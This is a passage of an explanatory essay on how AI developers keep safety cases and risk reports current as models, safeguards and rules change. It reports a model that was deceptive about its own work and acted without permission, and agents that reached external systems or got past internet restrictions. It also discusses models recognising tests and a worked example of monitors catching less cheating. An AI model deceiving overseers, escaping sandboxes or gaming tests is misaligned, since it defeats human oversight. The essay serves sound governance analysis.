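Models also change without getting a new name. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and applying safeguards as part of development. A developer can also rewrite the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, or connect it to new tools. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan tie every safety case to "a given context". A model that only answers questions is in a different context once it can make payments, even if nobody has retrained it.

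Safeguards may change more often than models. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to regularly update its classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, as people found new ways around them. If it couldn't install a fix immediately, it would adjust the model's instructions in the meantime, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Such a stopgap can be sensible by itself and still weaken a defence that the safety argument relies on, as deferred maintenance can on an oil platform.

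### What developers promise to update

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company sets out the evidence about its models, the measures that reduce the risks, and its reasons for continuing. Each new model gets a system card, which describes its abilities and test results, but not always a Risk Report.

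Between reports, Anthropic will publish an analysis of a single model if it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. If a model that only its own staff use poses certain risks that significantly exceed those already analysed, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis.

Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards in line with what a Risk Report describes, or to track and report noteworthy changes. Before making a change, a US nuclear plant has to decide whether it needs approval, while Anthropic may make the change first and usually explain it in the next report.

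OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI writes a Model Report, which it will update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The framework's three examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or connections that increase the risk, and a serious incident.

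This trigger is close to the definition of a stale safety case because it depends on whether the argument still holds rather than on how much the model has changed. OpenAI also says it documents the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification. Kelly and McDermid found that industrial safety cases often leave such assumptions out.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Like "material change" in the offshore rules, that phrase leaves room for judgement.

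In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier checkpoint, during training. It calls for safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so they were a goal and not yet a working rule. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

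| Source | What triggers an update | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Report | The calendar | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic, public model | A model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | When the company deploys it |
| Anthropic, internal model | Risks that "significantly exceed" those already analysed | Within 30 days of that finding |
| OpenAI, EU Model Report | The basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined" | After a new risk assessment, with a check every six months |
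| California law | A new model or a "substantially modified version" | Before or at deployment |
| OpenAI, training guidelines | "Continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run" | Before the run continues |

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before its public release. These reviews work like the hold points at UK nuclear sites, except that OpenAI conducts them itself.

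### Changes that could slip through

Anthropic's trigger for public models depends on capability, but a new model can be less safe without being more capable. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview that thezvi quotes that GPT-6.1 Astra got worse in two ways. It was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

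If a developer released a model with these faults and no new abilities, Anthropic's trigger wouldn't require a separate analysis. The system card might report the faults, and the next Risk Report would have to consider them. OpenAI's broader trigger should apply if someone noticed the faults. In this case, the company noticed them before the release.

Risk Reports can also lag behind releases by several months. Each report covers the models in public use on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model one day after that date and judges it only slightly more capable than the last, the report can leave it out, and the next report may come six months later. The model could therefore be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. At one release every six weeks, Anthropic could have released at least four more models by then.

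OpenAI's six-month check has a different gap, because the company won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. It avoids revising a report on a model it is about to replace, but people may keep using the old model, and the new one may never come out. If a developer had skipped an update because it expected to release a model that was then cancelled, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, the old report would have stayed in place. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and a serious problem with the old model would still require an update.

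Some arguments can become outdated when another company changes something. Anthropic may justify a decision partly by what it calls marginal risk, or how much its own models add to the danger that other companies' models already create. If a competitor withdraws a dangerous model or improves its safeguards, Anthropic's share of the risk could grow without any change at Anthropic. The Cambrian safety argument had a similar weakness, because it relied on a French system that its supplier later changed.

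Outsiders have few chances to catch a mistake in these documents before it matters. An offshore operator's revised safety case has no effect until the regulator accepts it. Anthropic, by contrast, must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the capability condition "a very high bar". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

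About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures. This check doesn't cover whether the results were sound, so it could miss an inaccurate report, as an audit of Millstone's procedures could have.

### Documents that fell behind

The clearest public case of a late document is minor. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports examine the risk that a model will secretly work against the people using it. Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, after the model's system card. The model was released that same month, so the report came at most nine days after the release. The published text was the external version of a report the company had prepared, so managers may have read the argument before they approved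 the release, but customers could not.

In 2024, Anthropic found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. This led it to extend the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The concern about rushing was reasonable, because some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. But the longer interval also lets more releases pass between evaluations.

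The rules can become outdated too. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was tightening its controls after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety rulebook, which it admitted was outdated.

OpenAI concluded from a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. It corresponds to the relief valve in the tank example, and the model's ability to find a way out corresponds to the pump. The claim that the sandbox will contain the model can become false when the model gets stronger, even if the sandbox still works as designed.

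In September, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. By November, OpenAI had decided that it should train frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a safety case before either incident, so outsiders can't tell whether a written claim had gone out of date or nobody had written one.

### Arguments with alarms attached

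*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed a way to find stale claims between reviews. Engineers first identify the parts of the argument they are least sure of, such as an assumption about how people will use the system. They then choose measurements that would show if one of these parts was failing, and write rules for responding. For example, an engineer might have to inspect a piece of evidence when confidence in it drops below a set level.

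In the tank example, a flow meter could feed its readings into the document, so nobody would have to remember that the new pump affected the safety claims. If the flow rose above 95 litres a minute, the software would prompt an engineer to check the claim that the valve can keep up with the pump. Above 100, it would mark the claim as unsupported and list everything else that depended on the flow rate, including the claim about the alarm.

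*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, adapts the idea to large AI models, borrowing methods from self-driving cars. It combines safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, with arguments that software can partly check. If a developer claims that its classifiers stop at least 99 percent of requests for help with a cyber attack, the indicator could be the share they stop in a daily test. If that share fell to 98 percent, the system would flag the claim and any decision that depended on it. People would then decide whether to revise the argument, repair the classifiers or withdraw the model. New test results, incidents or research could also lead to a revision.

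Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for an argument about cyber attacks. They didn't test it on a series of real releases, and no AI developer appears to have published results from such a test. The system's effect on the number of stale claims, or on the effort of upkeep, is therefore unknown.

AI developers use some parts of a system for keeping safety cases current. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape its training environment, which tests the sandbox against the models it must contain. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's training guidelines recommend a live monitor that can alert someone on call and pause a run automatically. Pausing a run protects people from the immediate danger but doesn't correct the safety argument that allowed the run. To correct it, developers have to link the alarm to a claim in that argument.

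The guidelines also recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what agents did. Without reliable records, a developer would struggle to work out which assumption had failed, as the investigators did on the Cambrian lines.

A dynamic safety case can monitor only what someone has thought to measure. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case overlooked the danger of an overflow during refuelling, so they wouldn't have chosen a measurement for it. Each indicator must also be independent of the thing it checks, which the signallers' screen on the Cambrian lines was not.

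### Small changes in a neural network

Engineers who use Kelly and McDermid's method to trace a change need known links to follow. The neural networks behind these models store what they have learned in a vast number of connected values. Further training can adjust many of these values at once, and developers have no diagram showing which behaviour depends on which value.

After an update to a model's coding, a developer can't assume that earlier evidence about its other behaviour still holds. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers had chosen unusually bad training data, so the result doesn't show how often a normal update has this effect.

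Engineers had a similar difficulty with the Nimrod and with the automation company's software. But a plant's engineers can at least inspect the equipment to see which parts are next to each other.

Modular safety cases could still help with the parts around a model, such as a classifier or a sandbox, because a developer can replace each one separately and state what it guarantees. OpenAI already uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, then increasingly on the model's own good behaviour as the model gains access to other systems.

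These layers aren't fully independent of the model, though. A monitor reads a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and it works better if the model writes down its intention to cheat. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of attempts to cheat when the model states its intention and 40 percent when it doesn't. If the old model stated its intention in 90 percent of attempts, the monitor caught 89.5 percent overall. If the new model does so in half of its attempts, the same monitor catches 67.5 percent. An update could therefore make a model more likely to cheat and also make the monitor worse at catching it.

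### What a rerun test can and can't settle

AI developers have one large advantage over plant operators, which is that they can automatically rerun many of their tests on every new version, without an outage or a crew. If the automation company could have checked every claim automatically, its engineers wouldn't have needed to guess which tests a change affected.

OpenAI runs automated tests before deployment and may run lighter ones when it updates a model. But these tests measure proxies for a danger. OpenAI says that some can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that a high score doesn't prove the model has it. The company therefore also uses expert testers, outside advice and expensive third-party evaluations, none of which it can rerun automatically.

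The need for judgement also grows as models approach a threshold, and automated tests are most useful when results are far from it. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

The same score can also mean less on a newer model. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If an old model passed a test because it behaved well, and a new one passed because it recognised the test, the evidence file would show identical results. OpenAI's guidelines suggest measuring how often models recognise that they are being tested, and blocking progress if the figure is too high. Developers would need to keep that measurement current too.

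Evidence can become outdated even if the model stays the same. People find better ways to instruct a model or connect it to tools, and it can then do things that it couldn't do in its original tests. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The tank's valve test similarly lost its value when the flow meter turned out to read high.

### Forty pieces of evidence every six weeks

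This example uses invented numbers to show how much difference it makes when tests are quick to rerun. Suppose a safety argument rests on 40 test results, and the developer releases a new version every six weeks, or about 8.7 times a year. Each test takes one hour of staff time to rerun, and an expert then needs six hours to decide whether the result still supports its claim.

| What the developer does | Hours per release | Hours a year |
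|---|---|---|
| Reruns all 40 tests and judges every result | 280 | 2,430 |
| Reruns all 40 and judges the 10 that the change seems to affect | 100 | 870 |
| Reruns all 40 and judges every result twice a year | 40, plus 240 at each half-yearly review | 830 |
| Reruns all 40 and judges none | 40 | 350 |

The full check would occupy about 1.4 people all year, which a large AI company could easily afford. Fully automating the tests would save only 40 of the 280 hours, or 14 percent, because most of the work is judgement. The total also depends on the kind of evidence. If five of the 40 items were exercises by outside experts that took 80 hours each to repeat, the work would rise to 675 hours per release.

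Judging only 10 results saves more work, but someone must know which 10 to judge. In a plant, recorded links can help to identify them. For a neural network, the developer could judge only the results that changed, but this would miss a test whose result stayed the same only because the new model had learned to recognise the test.

Suppose each release has a 1 percent chance of undermining any one item without changing its test result, and that these chances are independent. With 40 items, there is a 33 percent chance that a release undermines at least one. Over four releases, roughly the number between two half-yearly reviews, the chance is 80 percent. In this example, the argument would usually contain at least one undermined item by the time of the next review, even though the half-yearly schedule looks efficient in the table.

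AI could also do some of the judging, which would reduce the hours needed but make the check depend on the kind of system being examined. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence, developers should consider whether much of their key evidence is suspect.

### Releasing less often

The release schedule is the developer's choice, unlike the rate at which a pipe corrodes. If the developer in the example released a version every six months, judging all 40 results each time would take 560 hours a year, less than a quarter of the work at its original pace. Customers would wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes, so urgent fixes would need a faster release process.

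OpenAI says that its new requirements, including safety cases, are slowing its releases. On 30 November 2026, it proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company said that its pause in September had hurt it competitively, and that shared rules would let developers be cautious without falling behind their rivals.

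OpenAI has an interest in rules that bind its competitors, but Anthropic describes the same problem in its policy and declines to commit unilaterally to its recommendations for the whole industry. UK offshore operators face less of this problem because an operator that waits three months for the regulator to accept a material change knows that its competitors in British waters have to wait too.
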